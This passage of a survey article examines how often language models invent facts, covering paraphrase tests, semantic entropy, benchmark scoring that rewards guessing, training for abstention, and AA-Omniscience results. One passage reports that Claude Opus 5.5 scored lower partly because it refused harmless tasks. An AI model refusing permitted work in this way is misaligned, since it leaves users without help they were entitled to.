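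Newer models also lose correct answers when the wording changes. Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination-R1*, trained a small model to write paraphrases that keep a question's meaning but make another model get it wrong. They used only questions the tested model had first answered correctly, and counted an error only if a judge model rated the meaning as unchanged. Across three question sets and two versions of the paraphrasing model, GPT-5 failed on 4.5% to 10% of the questions after one paraphrase, and on at least one of five paraphrases for 12% to 26% of the questions. For Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, the corresponding ranges were 30% to 48% and 71% to 87%.

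These figures come from rewordings chosen to cause errors, so ordinary rephrasing should cause fewer. Some of the first correct answers were also probably lucky guesses, which the model might have gotten wrong if asked the same question again. Yu and colleagues found that further training on the paraphrases made models more accurate on reworded questions, so developers can reduce the problem.

### Using variation to detect confabulation

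Farquhar and colleagues use the variation between answers to detect confabulation. Their measure, semantic entropy, compares the meanings of several answers and ignores differences in wording.

The software asks the model the same question several times, usually with the random draw switched on. A second model then decides which answers imply each other, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", and puts those in one group. The calculation is

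semantic entropy = −Σ p × ln p

where p is the share of the answers that falls in each group. In the full version, the probabilities that the model gave to its answers determine p, while a simpler version just counts answers. If ten answers all mean Paris, there is one group with p = 1 and the entropy is 0. If they split evenly between two dates, it is 0.69, and ten different birthdays give 2.30. An ordinary entropy calculation over the exact wording would give a high value to ten phrasings of "Paris" and raise a false alarm.

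Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, semantic entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy over the wording. This makes it a useful but far from perfect signal. The simpler version works on any service that returns text, unlike the classifiers that use a model's internal numbers. However, it multiplies the computation needed, because the model must answer each question several times.

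Semantic entropy misses errors that a model repeats. If every sample wrongly recommends tetracycline, the entropy is 0. Ganesh and colleagues tested four other detectors based on uncertainty and found that they distinguished stable from unstable answers more clearly than right from wrong ones. Semantic entropy can also be high when a model makes no mistake, such as when it names a different French city each time it is asked for any city in France.

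### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind has built a test that both repeats and rewords its questions. It covers elementary tasks, such as counting how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly (2026) announced the test on 24 November in *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon*, and *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gives the full results.

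The benchmark has 544 prompts in 136 groups of four. Each group contains an original task and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same reasoning. The researchers kept only tasks that at least one model in a panel of earlier models had failed and that at least three out of four people had solved. Eighteen models then attempted each prompt six times, without search or other tools. The main score is the chance that a model gets 16 out of 16 attempts right, with four attempts at each prompt in a group.

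| Model | Right on one attempt | Right at least once in four attempts at a prompt | Right on all four attempts at a prompt | Right on all 16 attempts at a group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 97.9% | 95.6% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 95.3% | 91.5% | 73.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 83.6% | 52.6% | 18.6% |

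GPT-6.2 Astra has the highest score, 92.4%. It is right on 97.8% of attempts, so if its attempts were independent, it would get all 16 right 70% of the time (0.978¹⁶). Its score is higher than that because its failures are concentrated on a few prompts. Four attempts at one prompt gave both right and wrong answers about 0.4% of the time, compared with 31% for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

The leading model is highly predictable when a prompt is repeated, and most of its remaining errors recur. Recurring errors limit any detector that looks for variation, although a model that is wrong four times may give different wrong answers. Rewording a prompt has a larger effect than repeating it. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the groups with any failure had failures on just one of the four prompts.

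An AI judge attributed 73% of wrong answers to visual perception, chiefly misjudged positions or directions and miscounted objects. In another 8%, the model accepted a false premise or missed a change to a familiar question, such as a well-known riddle with one condition altered, and answered the original. These failures are closer to invention, but the test mostly concerns seeing and following simple procedures, so its scores are not hallucination rates. Some wrong answers would also not count as hallucinations because the model expressed doubt. The judge found that Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of their failed cases, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. A second judge gave lower figures but ranked the three companies in the same order.

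The tasks were designed to be hard for earlier models, so everyday requests should fail less often. Individual human raters got 90.8% right on the original tasks that remained in the test, below the best models' accuracy on one attempt. The researchers did not ask people to make 16 attempts at a group, so there is no human score comparable to the 92.4%.

### Do errors compound with every word?

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued in talks in 2023 that text written one token at a time cannot be controlled. Let e be the probability that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. Then

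P(the whole answer is correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

for an answer of n tokens. With an error probability of 1%, an answer of 100 tokens is correct 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 37% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could solve the problem.

Critics usually object that errors are not independent. But a similar product holds without independence, if each factor uses the chance of going wrong at that token given that the text is correct so far:

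P(correct) = (1 − e₁) × (1 − e₂) × … × (1 − eₙ)

The steep fall comes from assuming that every token has around a 1% chance of being wrong. In real text, most tokens carry little risk because grammar or the preceding words nearly determine them. If only five of the 100 tokens carry a 1% risk, such as those that give a name or a date, the answer is correct about 95% of the time. There are also many correct ways to word an answer, as the two descriptions of Feynman's birthplace show.

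LeCun's formula also assumes that the model never corrects a mistake. Suppose instead that a correct text has a 1% chance of going wrong at each token, and that once it does, the model has a 10% chance of correcting it at each further token. The chance that the text is correct then settles at 0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 91%, however long it gets. One could keep the formula by counting corrected texts as correct, but e would then be much smaller than the rate of mistakes, and the formula would no longer show that long answers must fail.

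Early assistants often failed to recover from a wrong answer. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023), Muru Zhang and colleagues asked questions that led models to answer yes or no before working out the reason. When the answer was wrong, the models often invented facts to support it. When asked about those facts separately, ChatGPT recognised 67% of its own mistakes and GPT-4 recognised 87%. The models could therefore have avoided many of the false statements if they had not already given an answer.

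Models that reason before answering are a better test of the formula, because developers can make them write more or less on the same tasks. Kelly and colleagues report results that allow this comparison.

| Model | Average reasoning tokens, low and highest setting | Right on one attempt, low and highest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Neon | 787 and 9,852 | 96.9% and 96.8% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 29 and 6,616 | 90.9% and 95.6% |
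| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 32 and 6,340 | 79.3% and 91.7% |

Gemini 4 Neon was as accurate on the highest setting as on the low one. If it had a fixed error rate per token that matched its accuracy on the low setting, its accuracy on the highest would have fallen to about 67%. The other two models became more accurate as they wrote more. Kelly and colleagues attribute the gains on text tasks to reasoning that catches slips. Smaller models still make the kind of mistake LeCun described. In 42 of 132 failures on simple text procedures, nearly all of them by the smallest models, the model reached the right result step by step and then gave a different final answer.

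A mistake in a model's reasoning tokens does no harm unless it reaches the answer, but every false sentence in a long biography stays in the text. If a biography makes 20 independent claims and each has a 99% chance of being right, the chance that the whole text is correct is 82%. With 100 claims, it is 37%, although the expected share of false claims is still 1%. The same would be true of a human biographer with the same error rate, or of a program that writes all its words at once. This fits the view of Kalai and colleagues that writing one token at a time is not itself what causes models to invent facts.

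An outside check can also keep a long text correct. Kelly and colleagues mention a formal version of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step of a proof. Lean rejects a proof with even one invalid step, so a person or machine writing one can find the error and try again, but most prose has no such checker.

### Do more capable models follow instructions better?

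Humanity's First Exam offers some evidence against a trade-off between breadth and control, in which models that can do more would follow instructions less reliably. Of the 40 groups of tasks it classes as mathematical and algorithmic, 13 test strict instructions about what to leave out or how to format an answer. The rest include tasks such as sorting lists and editing strings of letters by rule.

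| Company | Large model, right on all 16 attempts | Small model, right on all 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra, 98.3% | GPT-6 Luna, 30.0% |
| Google | Gemini 4 Carbon, 97.5% | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, 46.5% |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, 83.3% | Claude Haiku 5.5, 70.3% |

The large models write on at least as many subjects as the small ones, and they carry out these simple instructions much more consistently. Reasoning accounts for part of this consistency. On its low reasoning setting, Gemini 4 Carbon got all 16 attempts right in only 55.1% of these groups.

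The pattern has exceptions, such as Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 75.2% in this category, below the 85.3% of the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5. Kelly and colleagues attribute Opus 5.5's lower score on the whole test largely to refusals of harmless tasks, which are also failures to do what the user asked. The category also mixes instruction-following with other skills, and its tasks are short, so it doesn't measure how well a model would keep to 20 requirements over a long report.

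Models that follow familiar instructions well may also do worse on new ones. IFBench, a 2025 test from the Allen Institute for AI and its partners, uses 58 kinds of requirement that a program can check, such as rules about which words an answer must contain. Its developers chose requirements absent from earlier tests and found that most models did much worse on them because the models had become too closely fitted to the old ones. Reinforcement learning, in which a program rewarded answers that met the requirements, improved the results considerably. This suggests that the problem is more a gap in training than a limit on what fluent models can do.

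Software can guarantee that output follows a fixed format by blocking every token that would break it. Truth is harder to enforce. A program can count the words in any answer, but it can check a birthday only if it has a record of the date.

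## How post-training lowers or raises invention

A pretrained model seldom declines to answer, even when its internal state carries some sign that it lacks the fact. Developers can change this in post-training by showing the model sample answers or by scoring the answers it produces. Invention falls or rises depending largely on which facts the samples contain and which answers score highly.

### Learning from people's ratings

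*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into an assistant called InstructGPT. Contractors wrote sample answers for the model to imitate, then ranked several of the model's own answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a separate reward model to predict these rankings, then used reinforcement learning to adjust the assistant so that its answers earned higher scores from the reward model.

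On tasks such as summarising a supplied text, InstructGPT added information that was not in the text 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. On TruthfulQA, the test of popular misconceptions, it gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The drop from 41% to 21% shows that InstructGPT kept closer to a text in its prompt, but not that it declined to answer more reliably when it had never learned a fact. Ratings do supply examples of bad output, and in the theory of generation such examples remove the conflict between breadth and validity.

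Raters also preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's about 85% of the time. InstructGPT scored lower than GPT-3 on some public tests of reading comprehension, common sense and French-to-English translation. Ouyang and colleagues greatly reduced these losses by mixing ordinary pretraining text into the reinforcement learning, and raters liked the answers just as much, so most of the losses came from how the model was trained and not from the reduction in invention. InstructGPT still made up facts, and it sometimes gave long, hedging answers to simple questions.

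### What happened to GPT-4's calibration

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) records that post-training improved GPT-4's results on measures of factuality. The base and tuned models did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions, but post-training made calibration worse. OpenAI's plots, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that before reinforcement learning the probabilities GPT-4 gave to options A, B, C and D closely matched how often those options were right, and that afterwards they matched much less well.

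Post-training that rewards only right answers can make a model overconfident. Suppose that, based on the model's training, option A has a 70% chance of being right and option B has a 30% chance. The pretraining loss is lowest when the model gives the options exactly those probabilities. If the model instead gets one point for each right answer, choosing A and B in those proportions earns 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58 points on average, while always choosing A earns 0.7. The reward therefore pushes the probability of A towards 100%. The model gets more answers right, but its probabilities no longer show that it is wrong 30% of the time.

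*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compares three versions of Mistral-7B, a small open model. The base model and a version trained to imitate sample answers were better calibrated than a version that also went through preference tuning, which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. This is consistent with the type of loss affecting calibration, since imitation uses the same kind of loss as pretraining and preference tuning does not.

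The chat format may also contribute. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that earlier studies had tested tuned models only in that format, so they could not separate its effect from that of tuning. According to *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026), tuned models are significantly more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies the same answer.

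Post-training made GPT-4 both more factual and less calibrated, which the bound for base models allows, so worse calibration does not necessarily mean more invention. But with worse calibration, software can no longer rely on the model's token probabilities to decide which answers to withhold.

### Training on facts the model has not learned

Imitating sample answers may also teach a model to state facts it has no basis for, because the people who write the answers include facts that the model never learned in pretraining. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, tested this conjecture on a base model from Google's PaLM 2 family.

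The researchers first tested which facts the model already had. For each question, such as where a certain town is, they wrote ten prompts, each with different worked examples. The model answered each prompt once at temperature 0 and 16 times with random sampling. They classed a fact as unknown if all of these answers were wrong, as they were for 36% of the questions. They then built training sets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts and trained one copy of the model on each. They tested each copy on other questions when its accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked (after 5 to 10 passes through the data) and again after 50 passes.

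The table gives results for training sets that contained only one kind of fact and for a natural mixture. The last two columns cover only the test questions that the base model had always answered correctly at temperature 0.

| Facts in the training set | Accuracy, stopped early | Accuracy, 50 passes | Well-known facts, stopped early | Well-known facts, 50 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right at temperature 0 | 40.5% | 40.0% | 98.7% | 98.4% |
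| Sometimes right at temperature 0 | 43.6% | 43.2% | 98.4% | 97.5% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% | 95.6% | 55.8% |
| Natural mixture | 43.5% | 41.8% | 98.0% | 95.5% |

After 50 training passes through unknown facts, the model got only 55.8% of the well-known facts right. It now gave wrong answers to questions that the base model had answered reliably, so the training had done more than fail to teach it new facts. Gekhman and colleagues use lost accuracy as a stand-in for hallucination, which is reasonable here because the training examples never showed the model abstaining.

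The harm appeared late because the model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Across all the training runs, a simple formula predicted accuracy well:

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3 × K − 8.3 × U

K is the share of the training set that consists of known facts the model has learned to answer, and U is the share that consists of unknown facts it has learned to answer. If half the set is unknown, a model should score about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves.

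Developers can avoid most of the damage by stopping training early or removing the unknown facts, and neither remedy lowered accuracy. But removing the facts requires testing the model on every example first, and the examples kept for one model may not suit another. Training on facts the model sometimes got right gave better results than training only on the facts it knew best.

Unfamiliar training examples also affect the form of later answers. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) summarises a 2024 study by Kang and colleagues, who found that when a tuned model is asked about something unfamiliar, its answer imitates those paired with unfamiliar questions in training. A model trained to give exact birthdays for people it knew nothing about will therefore tend to give exact birthdays for other people it doesn't know. By the same reasoning, training it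 to answer those questions with "I don't know" should make it tend to give that answer to other unfamiliar questions.

### Why guessing pays

Developers also compare models and training methods by their scores on public tests. Kalai and colleagues argue that invention persists because most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with a probability q of being right earns q points on average by answering and 0 by abstaining, so guessing earns a higher average score whenever q is above 0. For example, a random guess at a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average.

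"Why Language Models Hallucinate" surveyed ten tests from influential leaderboards and found that nine give no credit for declining to answer. These include SWE-bench, which asks for repairs to real software, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields. The exception is WildBench, in which a judge model rates replies to real users on a scale of 1 to 10. Under its instructions, "I don't know" might earn 3 or 4, while a fair reply that contains some hallucinations would earn 5 or 6.

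The remedy they propose is to state a confidence target t in each question and subtract t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A right answer still earns 1 point and an abstention 0. The average score for answering is then

q − (1 − q) × t/(1 − t) = (q − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if q is greater than t, so answering is worthwhile only when the model's chance of being right is above the target. The table applies the rule to a model that is 80% likely to be right.

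| Target t | Penalty for an error | Average score for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.8 | Answer |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.6 | Answer |
| 0.75 | 3 | 0.2 | Answer |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 | Abstain |

(The first version of the paper misprints the penalty for a target of 0.75 as 2, which would make answering pay from a confidence of two thirds.)

Kalai and colleagues then tested whether scoring can make a useful safeguard look bad. They gave four leading models of the time SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. As a safeguard, each model answered every question twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they did, the first answer counted; if not, the model abstained. The error rates below are calculated from the published scores, so rounding may put them off by a point.

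| Model | Right, without and with the safeguard | Wrong, without and with the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% and 61% | 28% and 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% and 42% | 44% and 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% and 36% | 47% and 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% and 34% | 30% and 20% |

The safeguard removed more wrong answers than right ones for every model, but a leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank all four models lower for using it. When the researchers penalised errors and stated the scoring rule in the prompt, the safeguard raised every model's score. With the rule stated but no safeguard, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question.

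The argument establishes an incentive, but not how much invention it causes. Developers can also choose to ignore the incentive. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstains far more often than the older o4-mini and gets fewer SimpleQA questions right (16.0% against 20.6%) when the prompt does not mention scoring. When instructed to guess, GPT-5-mini got 21.8% right and o4-mini got 20.2%, so the newer model's extra abstentions did not reflect a loss of knowledge.

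### Rewarding factual answers and abstention

In 2023, Katherine Tian and colleagues used preference tuning to teach Llama 2, an open model from Meta, to favour the more factual of two answers. The tuned model made fewer factual errors in biographies and medical answers than Llama 2's standard chat version.

Later methods reward abstention directly. TruthRL, for instance, gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error, so answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 50%. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for abstaining significantly reduced wrong answers without severely harming performance, particularly in larger models.

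With a fixed reward, each model has only one level of caution. A doctor and a quiz player might want different levels from the same model. Wu and colleagues therefore tried to train one model to follow a target stated in the prompt, but its hallucination rate barely changed with the target. Other researchers suggested that a single model lacked the capacity to learn so many levels.

He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, instead traced the failure to a step in the training software. In a common method of reinforcement learning, the model responds to each question several times. The software subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward, then divides by the spread of rewards in the group. Suppose half the responses are wrong and half are abstentions. With a penalty of 1 for wrong answers, the rewards are −1 and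 0, which the calculation turns into −1 and +1. With a penalty of 9, the rewards are −9 and 0, but the calculation still gives −1 and +1. Because the size of the penalty is lost, the model cannot learn from such a group that a higher confidence target calls for more caution.

He and colleagues removed the division. Because large penalties could then dominate the training, they gradually scaled down the rewards for high targets, which leaves the best choice for each question unchanged. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 30,000 questions in mathematics and general knowledge and tested it on eight sets covering mathematics, science and factual recall. As the target rose from 10% to 90%, the model's average abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and the share of its answers that were right rose from about 68% to 81%, still short of the 90% target.

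They compared this method, called RLEC, with RLCR, a 2025 method by Damani and colleagues in which the model states a confidence c along with its answer. The reward is 2c − c² for a right answer and −c² for a wrong one. If the model is right with probability q, the average reward is 2qc − c², which is highest when c equals q, so RLCR rewards accurate confidence. For example, a model that is right 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% and 0.20 if it states 100%.

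The next table pools the results of all eight tests. The shortfall is how far the accuracy of the answers given fell below the target, averaged over the targets the model missed. At target t, the score gives 1 − t points for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention, and it is averaged over targets from 0 to 0.9. For RLCR, software withheld any answer whose stated confidence was below the target.

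| Model and training | Accuracy without abstention | Shortfall | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion parameters, rewarded only for right answers | 58.2% | 4.9 points | 0.167 |
| 4 billion, RLCR | 57.4% | 9.0 points | 0.235 |
| 4 billion, RLEC | 57.4% | 1.3 points | 0.214 |
| 30 billion parameters, rewarded only for right answers | 64.0% | 4.5 points | 0.195 |
| 30 billion, RLCR | 64.2% | 2.5 points | 0.236 |
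| 30 billion, RLEC | 64.1% | 0.1 points | 0.261 |

When the models had to answer every question, both methods left them almost as accurate as ordinary reinforcement learning did. This is good evidence that training a model to abstain need not damage its ability to answer. All eight tests ask for short or checkable answers, so they do not measure the quality of the model's writing.

RLEC also helped less on obscure facts than the pooled figures suggest. On SimpleQA-Verified, a revised version of SimpleQA, the larger model's shortfall was 36.8 points with RLEC and 37.2 with ordinary training. This implies that only about 9% of the answers it chose to give were right, close to the 8.3% it got right when it had to answer every question. Its score improved from −0.309 to −0.132 because it answered fewer questions, but it would still have scored higher by always abstaining. He and colleagues note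 that errors on such tests more often come from missing knowledge. Training can thus make a model more cautious, but on these questions it did little to help the model distinguish facts it had learned from those it had not.

### Does reasoning training increase invention?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers usually train them with rewards that depend only on the final answer. In 2025, OpenAI found in its own tests that two of these models, o3 and o4-mini, invented more facts about people than the earlier o1. Since o1 was also a reasoning model, reasoning alone could not explain the increase.

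Another early paper, *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), tested twelve models on three sets of questions and also found significantly more hallucination after large-scale reinforcement learning or training on long reasoning texts. A survey, *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), describes conflicting findings on imitation followed by reinforcement learning. One study found that the combination reduces hallucination, while either stage alone tends to increase it. Another found that reinforcement learning often increases hallucination even after imitation.

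*The Reasoning Trap* (2025) isolated the effect of reasoning by training two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to use software tools with the same data and rewards, but requiring only one copy to reason before acting. Invented tool use rose sharply in the copy that reasoned and moderately in the other.

Making a trained model reason for longer has smaller and less consistent effects. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) found that longer reasoning reduced hallucination in some models, such as Grok-3 mini, and increased it in others. In *PhantomBench* (2026), reasoning models hallucinated more than other models overall, but a larger reasoning budget did not raise the rate. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less on its medium reasoning setting than on its low one.

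*HalluWorld* (2026) tests models on artificial worlds in which the researchers can check every statement. GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 4.8% with reasoning off and between 4.8% and 5.0% with it on. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate rose from 7.2% with reasoning off to between 7.7% and 8.1% with it on. Most of that increase came from questions about causes, where its rate rose from 19.7% without reasoning to 27.1% at the highest reasoning setting. The test doesn't cover facts learned in pretraining, so the results may not apply to questions about real people.

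Later models show that training a model to reason need not make it invent more. OpenAI said in 2025 that GPT-5 hallucinates significantly less than its predecessors, "especially when reasoning". GPT-5-mini and o4-mini both reason before answering, but GPT-5-mini gave about a quarter as many wrong answers on SimpleQA. OpenAI has not published enough about their training to show which change caused the difference.

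### False statements on the way to a right answer

Reasoning training can teach a model false facts by rewarding all the text it writes before a right answer. *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training* (Atmakuru and Goyal, 2026) illustrates this with a question whose answer is Mount Everest. While reasoning, the model writes that Everest is in Arizona, then withdraws the claim and gives the right answer. The reward makes the whole text more probable, including the sentence about Arizona.

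To measure this effect, the researchers trained six open models with up to 30 billion parameters on trivia questions and on questions about a set of stories. They collected false statements from reasoning that had led to right answers, and made each one an option in a four-option multiple-choice question. They then compared how often the model chose the false statement before and after the training step that rewarded it. As a control, they did the same with false statements from questions not used in training.

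After training, the models chose the rewarded falsehoods 4.83 percentage points more often on average, compared with 0.17 points for the control. Withdrawing a statement made almost no difference. In a separate measurement, the probability of writing the rewarded falsehoods also rose sharply after the training step and stayed higher. The models also became 7.23% less likely, on average, to abstain on the questions concerned.

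An increase of under five points per statement is modest, but such statements are common. Between 27% and 55% of the sentences in the models' reasoning contained a false fact, depending on the model and the questions. Choosing a falsehood from a list is also easier than stating it unprompted, so the increase does not measure how often users would encounter one. The models' accuracy on new questions improved with training, so a developer who tracked only that accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

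A reward that also checks the reasoning can prevent much of this. *Chemical Chain-of-Thought Functions as a Hallucination-Prone Molecular Scratchpad* (2026) followed one family of chemistry models through training and measured the share of fabricated claims in their reasoning.

| Stage of training | Fabricated claims |
|---|---|
| Original general model | 34.7% |
| After imitating chemistry examples | 22.1% |
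| After reinforcement learning that rewarded only the answer | 22.6% |
| After reinforcement learning that also checked claims in the reasoning | 4.3% |

Performance on the chemistry tasks had levelled off before the last stage. By then, rewarding right answers had stopped improving the answers and had not made the reasoning more truthful. The final model's reasoning was about as long as before, so it did not reach 4.3% just by writing less. The method requires something to check each claim against, such as a molecule's structure.

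## How often models still invent facts when they answer from memory

Developers seldom publish exactly how they post-trained a commercial model, but outsiders can measure the result by asking it factual questions without a search engine or documents, so that it must answer from what it learned in training. On one prominent test, the most accurate model of December 2026 gives about 12 false answers to every 100 difficult questions. A rival gives about two, but it gets far fewer questions right.

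### How the test counts invention

*AA-Omniscience*, which the testing company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, began with 6,000 questions on 42 topics, including law, health, business and software. A program built on GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources and filtered out those that were too easy or ambiguous. Each has one short answer that usually only an expert would know. One question is which county contained the 79-acre farm at issue in a 1963 case before the Arkansas Supreme Court. Few texts are likely to mention the farm's location, so the statistical theory of pretraining predicts errors on questions like this.

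The prompt tells the model to give only the answer, and adds that admitting it does not know is better than being wrong. A second model then grades the reply. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coal coke, a fuel, to one decimal place, and the right answer is 24.8. The grader counts "25" as partly right, "28.0" as wrong, and a reply that the model is not certain as no attempt. Besides accuracy and the hallucination rate (wrong answers as a share of all questions not answered correctly), the test reports a net score:

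net score = 100 × (right − wrong) / all questions

The score runs from −100 to 100. A model would score 0 if it answered every question and got half of them right, or if it never answered. Only three of the 36 models in the first results scored above 0, so a model that never answered would have ranked fourth.

The test's definition of a wrong answer is close to the usual meaning of hallucination. A reply that admits ignorance and then names two possible answers is graded as not attempted rather than wrong. But the grading is strict in other ways. If the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a program, "1.5" is graded as wrong, although few people would call that an invented fact.

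The results do not show how often an assistant errs in everyday use. Most everyday questions are easier than these, which would lower the error rate. But few users tell a model it may decline to answer, which could raise it. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries, including the United States and Britain.

### The October 2026 revision

In October 2026, the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* explains that the company removed the 600 questions it had published, along with questions that had become too easy for current models. It also corrected ambiguous or faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on the new version because the questions changed, so scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

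Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported that Google's Gemini 4 Argon got 50% of the old questions right and had a hallucination rate of 15%. Four weeks later, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave Argon's results on the new questions as 48% and 4%. Because the questions changed, the drop in the hallucination rate doesn't show that Google eliminated nearly three quarters of the model's guesses in a month. The rate for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra barely moved, from 51% to 50%. One possible reason for the difference is that some of Argon's earlier errors came from faulty questions, which would matter more for a model that made few errors.

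### Learning more facts and guessing less

Claude Fable 5.2, on its highest reasoning setting, has the best accuracy (79%) and the best net score (67) in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, but when it doesn't produce the right answer, it gives a false one more often than not. A net score of 67 with 79 right answers per 100 questions means about 12 wrong answers. That is 12 of the 21 questions it failed to answer correctly, a hallucination rate of 57%. Because the published figures are rounded, the true rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

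Gemini 4 Carbon has the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, on its medium reasoning setting. At that rate, it gives at most four wrong answers per 100 questions, whatever its accuracy. On its high setting, Carbon answers 58% of questions correctly and has a hallucination rate of 11%. That rate applies only to the 42 questions per 100 that it doesn't answer correctly, so it gives about 4.6 wrong answers per 100 questions.

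The table shows results per 100 questions on the new version. The number of wrong answers, Fable 5.2's hallucination rate and Claude Opus 5.5's accuracy are calculated from the published scores.

| Model and reasoning setting | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, max | 79 | 12 | 9 | 57% | 67 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58 | 4.6 | 37 | 11% | 54 |
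| Claude Opus 5.5, max | 65 | 17 | 17 | 50% | 48 |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48 | 2.1 | 50 | 4% | 46 |

Fable 5.2 leads because it gets so many answers right, while the two Gemini models do well because they abstain on most of the questions they cannot answer correctly. Which is more useful depends on how much harm a false answer does. The net score subtracts one point for each error. With a three-point penalty, Fable 5.2, Carbon and Argon would score about 43, 44 and 42, practically a tie. With a nine-point penalty, they would score about −29, 17 and 29, putting Argon, which answers the fewest questions, in the lead. These comparisons are rough, because a model that was told about a heavier penalty might abstain more.

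The hallucination rate is also easy to misread because it is the share of wrong answers among only the questions a model doesn't get fully right. For every 100 questions, Fable 5.2 gets 12 wrong and leaves nine unanswered or gets them partly right, which gives a rate of 57%. If it learned the answers to those nine, it would have 88 right answers and the same 12 wrong ones, and its rate would rise to 100% without a single new false statement. A high rate in a very accurate model therefore partly reflects how few questions it doesn't get fully right.

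Anthropic's models have changed in a similar way over the past year. Claude 4.1 Opus, which had the highest net score when the test launched, answered 36% of questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 48%, or about 31 wrong answers per 100 questions. Fable 5.2 gives about 12 wrong answers per 100, but its hallucination rate is higher. The two models answered different sets of questions, but the newer set is harder for most models, so the drop in errors is probably real. The newer model makes fewer errors because it gets more answers right, and there is no sign that it is more likely to abstain when it lacks a fact.

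The hallucination rate is a share of the questions that a model did not answer correctly, but press reports often present it as a share of all questions. *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* (Voss, 2026) describes Carbon as "hallucinating at 4.2% on factual questions" and Grok 4.2 as hallucinating on roughly 22% of difficult ones. Both figures would be lower as shares of all questions.

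### Similar accuracy, fewer false answers

Several pairs of models from the same developer have similar accuracy but different error rates, so models don't always have to give fewer right answers to give fewer false ones.

In February 2026, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview as the successor to Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview* (2026) reports that the hallucination rate fell from 88% in the older model to 50% in the newer one, while accuracy stayed about the same. The newer model also improved at reasoning and coding while using only about 2% more tokens, so the drop in guessing did not come with a general loss of ability.

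The full results that *AA-Omniscience* had published by March 2026 give slightly different figures for the same pair and allow other comparisons. The next table shows results per 100 questions on the original set. The last pair combines those results with the September figures for Argon. Wrong answers are calculated from accuracy and the hallucination rate.

| Older and newer model | Right | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
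|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56 and 55 | 40 and 22 | 91% and 50% |
| OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5 mini, both on high | 25 and 24 | 60 and 41 | 80% and 54% |
| GLM-4.7 and GLM-5, from the developer Z.ai | 29 and 27 | 64 and 25 | 90% and 34% |
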